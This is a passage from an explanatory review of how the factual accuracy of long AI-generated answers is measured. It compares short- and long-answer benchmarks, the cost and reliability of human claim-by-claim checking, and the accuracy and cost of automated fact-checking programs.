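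Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model runs out of facts it has learned well. In support of this, precision fell more when GPT-4o kept writing about one topic than when it wrote about several. But a false birth date may be less likely than most mistakes to cause further errors. A wrong profession, for example, could plausibly lead to a whole invented career.

### Can short answers stand in for long ones?

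Wei and colleagues left open whether a model that does better on SimpleQA also writes more accurate long answers. Min and colleagues had already doubted that testing short answers was enough, because it misses errors that appear later in a text.

A model's short-answer score can differ widely from its accuracy in long answers. GPT-4o answered 38% of SimpleQA's questions correctly, but Wikipedia or web searches supported more than 90% of the claims in its biographies, where it could choose what to include. A short-answer score could still be useful if it predicted which facts a model would get right in a long answer, or which of two models would be more accurate.

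Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) tested the first possibility in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*. They used 600 Wikipedia articles, half among the most viewed and half among the least. For each article, a model wrote five short questions and one long question that asked for all five facts at once, and the researchers checked the questions by hand. Sixteen open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters answered both versions.

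All but the two smallest models were more accurate on the short questions. For a given fact, the short and long answers received the same verdict 73–78% of the time. If the two were unrelated, a model that was right 45% of the time on short questions and 35% on long ones would get matching verdicts about 52% of the time, so the verdict on a short answer helps predict the verdict on the same fact in a long one. But most of the matches were facts that the models got wrong both times.

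In the long answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. The model that wrote the questions may have tended to start with the best-known facts, which could explain some of the drop. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also found that a correct answer was more likely after a run of correct ones, and an error more likely after a run of errors. Long runs of correct answers are to be expected on popular topics, so this pattern alone doesn't show that mistakes cause more mistakes. The experiment with altered openings is better evidence, and it found almost no such effect. The models tested were far smaller than the leading ones, which may lose less accuracy when answering several questions at once.

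To examine the second possibility, we can compare fifteen larger models on the FACTS Leaderboard. The recall part has short questions, and the grounding part has long answers based on a document. The multimodal part has questions about images, which models typically answer in a paragraph or more, drawing partly on their own knowledge. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Recall | Grounding | Multimodal |
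|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 74.2% | 46.9% |
| Grok 4 | 58.6% | 54.7% | 25.7% |
| o3 | 57.1% | 36.2% | 39.9% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 69.6% | 44.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7% | 69.9% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 58.3% | 41.5% |

OpenAI's o3 ranked fourth of the fifteen models on recall and fourteenth on grounding, while GPT-5 mini ranked fourteenth on recall and seventh on grounding. Across all fifteen, the rank correlation between recall and grounding is about 0.28, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. With so few models, a correlation this small could easily be due to chance. The correlation between recall and the multimodal part is about 0.54.

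Factors other than length also contribute to this. In the grounding part, the facts are in the document, so a model needs to remember very little but must avoid adding anything of its own. A single unsupported claim also fails the whole answer, which penalises models that write more. The higher correlation with the multimodal part fits the idea that recall matters more when the model has to supply the facts, although that part also tests how well models interpret images. A fair test of whether performance on short answers predicts performance on long ones would have large models write long texts from memory and would score both short and long answers claim by claim.

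Methods developed on short answers don't fully carry over to long ones. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trained detectors to recognise hallucinations from the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers scored them by AUC, roughly the chance that a detector rates a hallucinated item as more suspicious than a correct one. On long texts, detectors trained on short answers scored about 0.10 lower than those trained on long texts, however much short-answer data they had. On short answers, detectors trained on long texts scored less than 0.05 below those trained on short answers.

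Developers can report both kinds of test. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the further training of existing models, lists SimpleQA Verified and FACTS Grounding separately. But one test of long answers may not be enough. Song and colleagues scored sixteen models on several kinds of long text and found that scores on one kind, such as biographies, didn't necessarily correlate with scores on another, such as long answers to questions.

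## What it costs people to check a long answer, and how reliable they are

When people check long answers claim by claim, the work costs roughly

cost = answers × claims per answer × minutes per claim × checkers per claim × hourly wage / 60

Researchers need to check more answers to distinguish two models that perform similarly. Longer answers contain more claims, and splitting the same text more finely produces more claims too. Checking a claim takes longer when the checker has to search for evidence instead of reading a page already chosen for them. Researchers assign extra checkers when they don't trust one person's verdict, and specialists charge more than general readers. Because these five factors multiply, doubling each one makes the work 32 times as expensive.

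Researchers have to pay nearly the whole cost again for each new model. The formula leaves out fixed costs, such as writing instructions and training checkers, which researchers can spread over several models. Min and colleagues, for example, gave every worker a two-hour qualification test before the checking for FActScore began.

### Biographies at about 20 seconds per claim

Having people check a biography for FActScore cost $4. InstructGPT's biographies contained 26 claims on average, ChatGPT's 35, and PerplexityAI's 41. Min and colleagues later used a program to score another 6,500 biographies by 13 models, and estimated that having people check them would have cost $26,000, or $2,000 per model.

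The freelancers earned $15 to $25 an hour. At $20 an hour, $4 buys 12 minutes, or about 21 seconds for each of 34 claims. The time per claim ranges from 14 seconds, at the highest wage and for the longest biographies, to 37 seconds, at the lowest wage and for the shortest. The checkers may have had even less time if the $4 also paid the separate workers who revised the split into claims.

The checkers could work at that speed because they received a finished list of claims and had to consult only English Wikipedia. Each task also contained all three models' biographies of the same person, with about 100 claims between them, so a checker could read the article once and use it for every claim. Researching an unfamiliar person's life from scratch would take longer.

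Chiang and Lee studied biographies that merge people with the same name, and paid annotators $2 to check each paragraph. A paragraph had about 21 claims and took three to five minutes, or 9 to 14 seconds per claim. The annotators also decided how many people the paragraph seemed to describe and matched each one to a Wikipedia page, but the researchers had already collected the possible pages. Checking all 300 paragraphs cost about $660, including a second check of a tenth of them. People judged a sample from *MUCH* at a similar speed, roughly 350 claims an hour.

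### When there is no single page to read

The replies in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* answered questions about misleading information that had spread on Japanese social media, such as whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free. Most of these topics have no encyclopedia article. Three professional annotators judged every claim, spending 294 hours in total, or about three minutes per verdict. The work cost about $7.50 per claim, and the average reply contained 11.3 claims, so checking one reply cost about $85. Checking one reply from another model to each of the 85 questions would add about $7,200.

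Checking a claim in FActScore cost about 12 cents, so these claims were more than 60 times as expensive to check. By the formula, this is because each verdict took almost nine times as long, each claim had three checkers instead of one, and an hour of work cost about 2.4 times as much, assuming the whole $7.50 went on labour.

Three minutes was enough only because a program had already done the searching. It collected up to ten pages per claim from a list of approved websites, and the annotators looked for evidence in them. They used 667 of the 10,011 pages. For 29% of the claims, they read the pages and still couldn't decide, which takes as long as reaching a verdict and probably longer.

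Checking only the claims that directly answer the question would save money. These made up a quarter of the Japanese set, so the cost per reply would fall from $85 to about $21. The measured error rate would hardly have changed, because among the claims that the evidence settled, it contradicted 22% of the direct answers and 22% of the supplementary claims. The shortcut might change the error rate for other topics, though, and somebody still has to sort the claims by importance.

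Long sources also make checking slower and more expensive. *FABLES* (2024) had people check summaries of whole books, and hired only people who had already read the book. Each annotator checked five summaries of one book, which took around ten hours and cost $200 to $250. Judging by the five summaries for which the study gives a count, each contained about 25 claims, so checking a claim took almost five minutes and cost a little under $2. Having to read the book first would have added many hours.

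For medical texts, checkers need some training in the subject. *Summarizing, Simplifying, and Synthesizing Medical Evidence* (2023) hired three workers through the freelance platform Upwork to assess GPT-3's summaries of medical studies. Each worker took 15 to 20 minutes to judge a sample based on a single study, which consisted of a standard summary and one in plain language. Checking 100 such samples and 50 based on several studies cost just over $3,700, or about $25 per sample. The researchers hired fewer people than they would have on a general crowdworking site, because specialists cost much more.

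### Research reports

Reports that an AI system writes after searching through dozens of papers are the most expensive material to check. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) collected verdicts on 944 claims from 20 such reports, which took more than 400 hours of expert work, or about 25 minutes per claim. At the average wage of about $30 an hour, each claim cost roughly $13. Each claim is a whole sentence, and it counts as supported only if every part of it is supported.

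The 25 minutes cover four rounds of work. In the first, the experts judged the claims alone, and in the other three they reviewed verdicts from increasingly capable programs. The first round took 65.5% of the experts' time on the main test set. If the share was similar for the remaining reports, an expert working alone spent about 17 minutes per claim.

At these rates, checking a report with 200 claims would take about 55 hours for the first round and 85 hours for all four, at a total cost of around $2,500. Three specialists working through all the rounds independently would take more than 250 hours. These estimates may be too high for an average report, because Huang and colleagues selected difficult claims. But they found in a pilot that a single hard claim could take hours to check, and that a report could contain hundreds of claims that need checking.

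They kept the work manageable by sampling about 40 sentences per report. In their example quotas, three-quarters of the sample comes from the top two of five levels of importance, which include the report's main conclusions and the key evidence for them. Within each level, they favoured sentences that an automatic checker had marked as doubtful.

This is a sensible way to find serious errors, but it makes the results hard to generalise. Excluding errors the researchers planted as a test, 27% of the sentences in the test set were unsupported. The share in the full reports is probably lower. A random sample of 40 sentences from a 200-sentence report would avoid this bias, but an estimate of 27% would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 12 percentage points.

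The table puts the studies with a price per claim side by side.

| Material | What the checker received | Time per verdict | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged biographies (Chiang and Lee) | List of claims, possible Wikipedia pages | 9–14 seconds | $0.10 |
| Biographies (Min and colleagues) | List of claims, one encyclopedia | About 20 seconds | $0.12 |
| Replies about Japanese rumours | List of claims, up to ten pages for each | 3 minutes | $7.50, with three checkers |
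| Book summaries (*FABLES*) | List of claims, a book they had read | About 5 minutes | $1.60–$2.00 |
| Research reports (Huang and colleagues) | Selected sentences, the full report | About 17 minutes alone, 25 in all | $13 |

Hourly rates vary about threefold between the rows, but the time per verdict varies 100-fold or more, so most of the difference in price comes from how much the checker has to find and read.

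### How often checkers agree

Researchers usually measure how reliable checkers are by having two people check some of the same texts. Min and colleagues did this for a tenth of their data. The two checkers gave the same verdict on 96% of the claims from InstructGPT, 90% of those from ChatGPT and 88% of those from PerplexityAI. Chiang and Lee also had a second person check a tenth of their paragraphs. Agreement was 74.4% for Llama-13b-chat and 85.3% for Tulu, both open models, and 84.2% for ChatGPT.

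These percentages look better than they are when most claims deserve the same verdict. In *FactBench*, Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had two people judge each of 4,467 statements from model replies. They agreed on 85.9% of the verdicts, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.57. Kappa is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

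so the two figures imply a chance agreement of about 67%. Two people who each marked 79% of the statements as factual at random would reach that level without reading any of them.

The same formula gives rough kappas for the two biography studies. The table assumes that both checkers used each label as often as it appears in the full results. For the merged biographies, it groups all claims that aren't supported under one label.

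| Texts | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Estimated kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies by InstructGPT | 96% | 39% | 0.93 |
| Biographies by ChatGPT | 90% | 45% | 0.82 |
| Biographies by PerplexityAI | 88% | 55% | 0.73 |
| Merged biographies by Llama | 74% | 66% | 0.25 |
| Merged biographies by Tulu | 85% | 72% | 0.47 |
| Merged biographies by ChatGPT | 84% | 85% | About 0 |

The last three rows are based on only ten paragraphs per model, so the zero for ChatGPT is a rough estimate. Still, agreement seems to have been much weaker in this study than the raw percentages suggest. One possible reason is that annotators first had to match the paragraph to a real person. If two annotators chose different men called John Stewart, they would disagree about many claims at once.

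Agreement also falls when people have to mark exactly what is wrong. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) describes RAGTruth, a collection of model replies in which two annotators, paid $25 an hour, marked the hallucinated passages. They agreed on 91.8% of the replies but only 78.8% of the passages. For the medical summaries, the average kappa between annotators was 0.59.

Min and colleagues sorted their annotators' disagreements by cause and found that 21% came from plain mistakes. For instance, one annotator missed that the cricketer Jack Leach bats left-handed because the information was in a table on the England team's page. Most of the other disagreements were about debatable claims. One biography called a building the first in Edmonton with a LEED certificate, an award for sustainable construction, but Wikipedia described it as the city's first project to achieve LEED Gold, a particular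 level of that award. Whether a checker accepts the biography's claim depends on how strict they are.

### Errors that agreement can't reveal

As with the reference answers to short questions, agreement between checkers can't rule out shared mistakes. For the Japanese replies, two more annotators relabelled 50 of the claims, and all the verdicts matched for 94% of them. But these annotators were given the passage that the original verdict was based on. Their agreement therefore shows that people interpret a given passage in the same way, but it is little evidence that the original annotators found the right passage.

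*FABLES* tested whether annotators were consistent with themselves. For five books, the researchers found 46 claims in the first summary that had the same meaning as a claim in the last. The annotator had given both claims the same verdict in every pair, with three other summaries in between. This suggests that the annotators weren't careless, but an annotator who had misremembered part of the book would probably make the same mistake twice.

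A second checker may also defer to the first. Huang and colleagues noticed this in their pilot when the second checker's expertise didn't quite match the topic. For example, a specialist in training language models by reinforcement learning was slower and less accurate on a report about retrieval, where a model looks up documents before it answers. Checkers in this position often went along with the main annotator, which raised agreement without improving the verdicts.

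The researchers also found labels in an older benchmark, SciFact, that its own evidence didn't support. For example, SciFact labeled as true the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The study behind the label found no convincing link for common variants of the gene, but it also found a rare mutation more often in patients than in healthy women, although that result was statistically uncertain. The study therefore didn't support a claim about the whole gene. The researchers looked at 29 of 188 SciFact claims on which their own program disagreed with the label, and found this kind of mismatch in 12.

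Extra checkers do help with evidence that is easy to overlook, provided the rule for combining their verdicts allows for some of them missing it. In the Japanese study, a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" overrode "not enough information", even if only one of the three annotators had found evidence. Suppose each annotator has a 70% chance of finding the decisive passage, independently of the others. At least two of them will find it 78% of the time, but at least one will find it 97% of the time, so this rule settles more claims than a majority vote would. But one annotator who misreads a page can overrule two who correctly found nothing.

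### Specialists and planted errors

A more direct test is to secretly mix in claims whose correct verdict the researchers already know. Huang and colleagues did this with specialists who judged reports on their own subjects.

The study recruited doctoral students in fields such as public health, control theory and environmental engineering. Each wrote six research questions on topics where they had published at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author. For each student, three AI systems, two commercial and one open, produced two reports each. The student then chose the report from each system that they felt most confident checking. The test set has 15 reports, so at three per student, the results probably come from only five people.

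The researchers made most of the known-answer checks by taking real sentences from the reports and adding errors like those they had seen in a pilot study. Some changes attributed a finding to the wrong paper, some reversed cause and effect, and others dropped a qualification or extended a result to a field where nobody had tested it. The remaining checks were true sentences that cited a source and made a narrow claim, such as a specific statistic. A language model confirmed that the cited source supported each sentence, and a person then reviewed the sentences.

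The students knew they had to pass hidden tests to receive full pay. Working alone, they gave the right verdict on 60.8% of these tests, although they reported high confidence in their judgements. About a month later, the researchers showed them the tests and explained how the tests were made, and the students confirmed 99.3% of the intended verdicts. The answer key was therefore probably sound, although people may be less likely to dispute an error once someone has pointed it out.

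The students' score mainly measures how many errors they missed, because the test set had a very unusual mix of claims. Of the 143 claims in the final set, 120 contained planted errors and 23 were true. Marking every claim as unsupported would have scored 84%, well above the students, while accepting every claim would have scored 16%. The result therefore doesn't show that specialists get four out of ten claims wrong in general.

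A score of 60.8% means the students gave 87 correct verdicts. Several combinations of correct verdicts on planted errors and on true sentences would give this score. For each combination, the last column shows how accurate the students would be on ordinary sentences if 27% of those sentences were unsupported, as in the rest of the test set.

| True sentences accepted | Planted errors caught | Accuracy with 27% unsupported |
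|---|---|---|
| 23 of 23 | 64 of 120 (53%) | 87% |
| 18 of 23 | 69 of 120 (58%) | 73% |
| 12 of 23 | 75 of 120 (63%) | 55% |

The students might therefore have judged nearly nine in ten ordinary sentences correctly, or only a little more than half. In all three cases, they missed between 45 and 56 of the planted errors. Even if they had misjudged every true sentence, they would have missed 33.

Missed errors also make the tested model look better. In the first row of the table, checkers would report that about 14% of ordinary sentences were unsupported when the true share was 27%. This estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Planted errors could be easier to spot, because a changed sentence may no longer fit the rest of the report, or harder, because the researchers made some changes subtle on purpose.

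With 143 checks, the margin of error is about eight points on either side of 60.8%, and it is larger if the five students differed much from one another. Fatigue is a more likely cause of the missed errors than a lack of qualifications or motivation. In the pilot, annotators concentrated well on the first few claims but became less accurate as they worked through a long report. The students later did much better when they reviewed a program's verdict and reasons instead of checking claims from scratch.

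### What papers reveal about their checkers

Few studies test their checkers this way, and many say little about who the checkers were. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers from leading language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, all of which had people evaluate long texts written by models. The researchers looked for 20 details that a reader would need to judge or repeat the evaluation, and half the papers reported seven or fewer.

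| Detail | Share of papers that report it |
|---|---|
| Number of texts or other items that people judged | 85% |
| Number of annotators | 77% |
| Pay | 29% |
| Any procedure for ensuring the quality of the annotations | 22% |
| Statistical measures such as confidence intervals | 9% |
| Power analysis | 0% |

Among papers with more than one annotator, 51% reported how much the annotators agreed. Researchers who leave a detail out of a paper may still have done the work properly, but readers can't tell.

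The missing power analyses are relevant to cost because a power analysis calculates, before a study, how many items it needs to detect a difference of a given size. Among papers that stated the number of items, the median was 170. If these were independent claims and about 80% of each model's claims were supported, a difference of less than 8 or 9 percentage points between two models could easily be due to chance.

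Researchers would need to check about 1,090 independent claims from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 75% accuracy. This would cost about $130 per model at the FActScore price, or about $8,200 at $7.50 per claim. Claims from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together, so the number required in practice would be higher.

*Who Annotates in NLP?* by Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) covers a longer period and includes people who build datasets as well as those who evaluate models. The researchers used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. For 90.4% of the tasks, the papers described how annotators were recruited, but they mentioned training for only 18.7% and made the guidelines available for 34.1%. Papers reported less when people evaluated a model's output than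 when they built a dataset. This is worrying because such evaluations often support a paper's main claim.

Both surveys ran into the problems they describe when their own papers were annotated. Kunilovskaya and colleagues had people annotate 41 papers as a reference set, which cost about €6,300 in staff time, or roughly €150 per paper. The annotators agreed on 79.2% of the entries before discussing their differences. Mei and colleagues trained their annotators for three weeks and reached 81% agreement on yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.51. Most of these questions were only about whether a paper reported something, which should be easier to judge than whether a medical claim is true.

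The share of conference papers on long texts that include human evaluation has also fallen. Mei and colleagues put it at 61% in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 43% in 2025. The number of papers with human evaluation nearly doubled from 2023 to 2025, from 446 to 872, but the total number of papers on long texts grew even faster. The percentages are approximate because language models sorted the papers, and some of those they selected did not qualify.

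### What more money would buy

A larger budget would fix some of these problems. Researchers could have two or three people check every claim instead of only a tenth of them, and check enough claims to distinguish models with similar accuracy. They could pay for longer searches, which would probably catch mistakes like the one about Jack Leach. They could also divide a long report among several checkers so that nobody has to judge hundreds of claims while tired, although each checker would need time to become familiar with the report.

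It is less clear that a higher wage would make the same person more accurate. The doctoral students still missed many of the planted errors, even though they earned more than research assistants in their region and had to pass the hidden tests to receive full pay. Paying them for more hours might have helped more than raising their hourly wage.

Paying checkers more would not settle whether LEED Gold counts as a LEED certificate. Clearer instructions could make them treat such cases the same way, but someone would still have to choose between the strict and the lenient reading, and that choice would affect the score. Better-paid checkers also can't find evidence that nobody has published. A wider search might have settled some of the undecided claims in the Japanese study, but others probably had no answer on any website.

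Specialist knowledge is also scarce. *FABLES* could not have several people check every book, partly because of the cost and partly because it was hard to find several people who had read the same one. Just as few people may know the exact topic of a research report well. Higher pay could persuade more of them to take part, but training new specialists takes years, and by then the model that wrote the report will be out of date.

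## Automated checkers and the human work they still need

Min and colleagues paid $4 to have people check one biography, and checking a research report can take specialists more than fifty hours. Most researchers who score long answers therefore use an automated checker, a program that splits a text into claims and has a language model judge them. This is harder than grading short answers, which only requires comparing a reply with a reference answer, because the checker must also find the evidence.

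### One claim through the procedure

Most automated checkers follow roughly the same five steps:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own.
3. Search for evidence.
4. Have a language model judge the claim against the evidence.
5. Divide the number of supported claims by the total.

Zhao and colleagues discuss a biography of Lanny Flaherty that names the director of *The Devil's Advocate*. The first step in checking it might produce the claim "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", which can't be checked without knowing which film it means. The second step replaces "the film" with the title. A web search then finds a page that names Hackford as the director, the judging model marks the claim as supported, and the program counts it as such when calculating the biography's factual precision.

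Four well-known checkers carry out these steps differently. BAFE is the one that Zhao and colleagues built themselves.

| Checker | What it splits out | How it makes claims readable alone | Where it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore's program | Everything | It doesn't | Five passages from the person's Wikipedia page |
| SAFE | Everything | A separate model call for each claim | Google, five searches per claim by default |
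| VeriScore | Verifiable claims only | While splitting, using neighbouring sentences | Google, one search per claim |
| BAFE | Everything | Only if Wikipedia doesn't support the claim | A Wikipedia page, then one Google search if needed |

FActScore's program would reject the claim about Hackford because the program reads only Flaherty's page. SAFE would probably find the right page, but it might discard the claim first. After rewriting a claim, it asks a model whether the claim is relevant to the original question, and a claim about a film's director may not seem relevant to an actor's biography. Song and colleagues found that this filter removed claims that could have been checked. Zhao and colleagues left the filter out of BAFE because they saw no completely irrelevant statements in current models' replies. In 2023, though, about one in seven of PerplexityAI's claims was irrelevant.

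### Agreement, price and time

Zhao and colleagues compared three of these programs on 786 claims from biographies. Three people with full internet access judged every claim, and the majority verdict counted as correct.

| Checker | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore's program | 70.0% | $0.02 | 40 seconds |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
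| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

All three cost far less than the $4 that Min and colleagues paid. FActScore's agreement is low partly because its program checks whether Wikipedia supports a claim, while the people could accept evidence from anywhere.

BAFE did better than SAFE with a fifth as many Google searches per claim. Zhao and colleagues say this is because SAFE's repeated searches often returned the same results, and because search snippets leave out context that a full Wikipedia page provides. But the two programs also differ in other ways, and the researchers were testing their own method.

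SAFE's price depends heavily on the model that runs it. With GPT-4, Song and colleagues needed 35 minutes for 100 claims, and the fixed instructions for rewriting and filtering alone cost about $1.70. Wang and colleagues ran it in 2026 with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini. For an average answer of about 31 sentences, SAFE extracted 94 claims and made 94 searches and 125 model calls, compared with 34 searches and 45 calls for VeriScore. Since the number of searches matched the number of claims, this version seems to have searched only once per claim. At five searches per claim, it would have made about 470.

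When most claims are supported, a checker's agreement with people can look better than it is, just as agreement between two people can. Wang and colleagues instead report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported sentences that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported sentences that it rejects, so a checker that accepts everything scores 50%.

By this measure, SAFE averaged 53.5%, hardly better than accepting everything. VeriScore averaged 64.5% and Wang and colleagues' ElementCheck 64.8%. All three used GPT-4o-mini. These figures exclude sentences on which a checker gave no verdict, about a quarter for VeriScore and a fifth for ElementCheck. On the sentences both covered, VeriScore scored slightly higher, though the difference could be due to chance.

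A test of one part of ElementCheck shows that a checker can have high overall accuracy while missing most errors. With a single round of searching, the program accepted 94.5% of the supported sentences but rejected only 16.1% of the unsupported ones, for an overall accuracy of 79.3%. These figures imply that about 80.5% of the sentences were supported, so accepting every sentence would have been slightly more accurate. When the program searched again for the parts it was unsure about, it rejected 52.0% of the unsupported sentences, more than three times as many as before. Its accuracy rose by only 2.5 points, however, because it also rejected more of the supported sentences.

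Giving the model more evidence in the first round didn't help. With twenty search results instead of ten, the program rejected only 10.9% of the unsupported sentences. Wang and colleagues suspect the extra text distracted the model.

### Accurate averages from wrong verdicts

Min and colleagues report that their program estimates a model's FActScore with an error of less than two percentage points. This is the error of the average, which depends only on the difference between two kinds of mistakes:

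estimated score − true score = (claims wrongly accepted − claims wrongly rejected) / all claims

If a checker wrongly accepts ten claims out of 100 and wrongly rejects ten others, the errors cancel out, so the score it gives is correct even though a fifth of its verdicts are wrong.

The researchers tried several versions of the program. One has ChatGPT read the retrieved passages and answer "True or False?" about the claim. Another gives that task to a small LLaMA model and adds a second test, which hides each word of the claim in turn and estimates from a text collection how likely that word is. This version accepts a claim only if it passes both tests.

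| Who or what judged the claims | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| LLaMA with word test | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |
| ChatGPT with passages | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |
| Coin flips | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The error stays below two points only if the LLaMA version scores InstructGPT and ChatGPT, and the ChatGPT version scores PerplexityAI. The LLaMA version scores PerplexityAI almost ten points too low. Someone testing a new model wouldn't know which version to trust without having people check some of the model's claims. Min and colleagues recommend running both versions.

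Judging claims by coin flip gives an average only 7.5 points off for InstructGPT, so a small average error doesn't show that individual verdicts are reliable. To measure those verdicts, Min and colleagues calculated an F1 score for finding unsupported claims, which is the harmonic mean of the share of rejected claims that really are unsupported and the share of unsupported claims that the program rejects. On ChatGPT's biographies, the LLaMA version scored 70.5 and the ChatGPT version 80.2, so the LLaMA version was worse at judging individual claims even though its average was better.

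The 70.5 also allows a rough estimate of how many verdicts were wrong. About 41% of the claims were unsupported, and the program's average was off by only 0.4 points, so it must have rejected about as many claims as it should have. That means the two shares must both be about 70.5%. The program therefore missed about 30% of the unsupported claims, or 12% of all claims, and wrongly rejected about as many supported ones. In total, roughly a quarter of its verdicts were wrong, but the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out in the average.

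That may be good enough for comparing models, but not for telling a reader which sentence to distrust. Min and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts by the ChatGPT version and traced most of them to the search. In 70% of them, the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence, and in 17% other passages misled the model. Only one wrong verdict came from misjudging the right passage. The LLaMA model also made mistakes based on its own assumptions. Without the word test, it labeled as true the claim that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name, although Wikipedia describes him as Canadian.

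Rankings are more stable than scores, but they can change too. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) rebuilt the program with open models and rescored the same biographies, written by ten models. GPT-4 got 50.1%, compared with 73.1% from the original ChatGPT version and 59.9% from the LLaMA version. The new scores had a correlation of more than 0.99 with both older sets, and the ranking stayed almost the same. The paper reports no change in ranking, but the LLaMA version puts ChatGPT half a point ahead of GPT-4, while the other two put GPT-4 ahead by 1.5 and 3.6 points. The high correlation mostly reflects the large gaps between strong and weak models, so it is weak evidence about the order of two models with close scores.

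### Where checkers break down

Biographies suit automated checkers because a single page often has enough evidence to check a claim. In *DeepFact*, Huang and colleagues tested checkers on research reports, where the evidence for one sentence may be spread over several papers. They also built an agent, DeepFact-Eval, which reads the whole report for context, searches for papers and summarises them, then asks follow-up questions about each paper to find details the summaries left out. If the evidence is still insufficient, it searches once more.

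The first two columns of figures and the cost come from the study. The share of unsupported sentences rejected is an estimate based on the study's other results.

| Checker, using GPT-4.1 | Accuracy | Supported sentences accepted | Unsupported sentences rejected | Cost per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 41% | About 80% | Negligible |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 58% | About 59% | Negligible |
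| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 99% | About 22% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten sentences at a time | 76.3% | 89% | About 56% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval, one at a time | 83.4% | 88% | About 77% | $1.16 |

FIRE, which keeps searching until it is confident, was the best of the four older checkers. But about 61% of the sentences were supported, so marking every sentence as supported would have done better than any of them.

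The older checkers often reject a sentence because their search found nothing. The scoring made this worse for checkers that split sentences into claims, since one rejected claim was enough to reject the whole sentence. If a true sentence contains five claims and a checker has a 16% chance of wrongly rejecting each, it will accept the sentence only 42% of the time (0.84^5), close to SAFE's 41%. GPT-Researcher, a general research agent, instead accepts almost anything on a related topic.

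Checking ten related sentences together cuts the price of DeepFact-Eval by more than 80%, from about $230 to about $40 for a report with 200 sentences. Having specialists check the same report would cost around $2,500. Accuracy falls by seven points, and Huang and colleagues describe the loss of quality as minor. Nearly all of the loss is in catching errors. The agent accepts as many supported sentences as before, but it catches about 56% of errors, down from about 77%.

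*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (October 2026) examines how much a checker's apparent skill depends on test conditions. Six models judged 1,738 claims from the replies about Japanese rumours, and the study varied what each model received. Scores are in macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the labels "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". Random guessing scores about 0.31.

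With only the claim, the models scored between 0.44 and 0.60. When they also received the passage on which the human annotators had based their verdict, they scored between 0.69 and 0.77. When they had to find the evidence in excerpts from up to ten pages, they scored between 0.46 and 0.71. A test that supplies the right passage therefore makes weak and strong checkers look alike. Even the test with ten pages was easier than real checking, because whenever the annotators had cited a passage, the excerpts included it.

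In some tests, the models also received the original question and full reply to help them work out what each claim referred to. This context badly misled the four smaller, open models. Given the right passage, LLM-jp-4 labelled 54% of the claims as supported without this context and 93% with it. It seems to have treated the reply as evidence for the claims taken from it, despite instructions to use it only for resolving references. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 were much less affected. For a weaker model, rewriting claims so that they make sense alone may therefore be safer than supplying the context.

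All six models were also less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones. With a full page of evidence, Sonnet 5 judged 77% of supplementary claims correctly but only 67% of direct answers. The mix of verdicts was nearly the same in both groups, so it doesn't explain the gap. There are far more supplementary claims, so an average over all claims mostly reflects accuracy on the claims that matter less to the reader.

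### Checking costs more than writing

Checking a text costs more than writing it, even when a machine does both. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven models write misleading news articles and used an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check them. On average, an article cost 1.45 cents to write and 17.86 cents to check, 12.4 times as much. The ratio ranged from 3.6 for articles by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most expensive writer, to 169 for those by Grok 4.1 Fast, which cost 0.13 cents each to write.

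Web searches, at an assumed price of 2.5 cents each, made up about two-thirds of the checking cost. The agent made between four and five searches per article, far fewer than a program that searches for every claim. SAFE's 94 searches per answer would cost $2.35 at this price. Other search services are much cheaper. Zhao and colleagues, for example, paid 49 cents to check a whole answer. A cheaper language model would leave most of the cost in place, because it wouldn't lower the price of a search.

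For someone testing models, checking will usually take up most of the budget. A thousand articles from Grok 4.1 Fast would cost about $1.30 to write and $216 to check.

### When the human labels are wrong

All these comparisons except the one on cost treat human verdicts as correct. If a checker and the people it is compared with make independent mistakes on yes-or-no verdicts, and they are right with probabilities *a* and *h*, they agree with probability

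*a* × *h* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *h*)

A perfect checker (*a* = 1) therefore agrees with people only as often as the people are right. If people are right 90% of the time, a perfect checker can't score above 90%, so BAFE's 89.3% could be close to the limit. Mistakes that the checker and people share make agreement too high.

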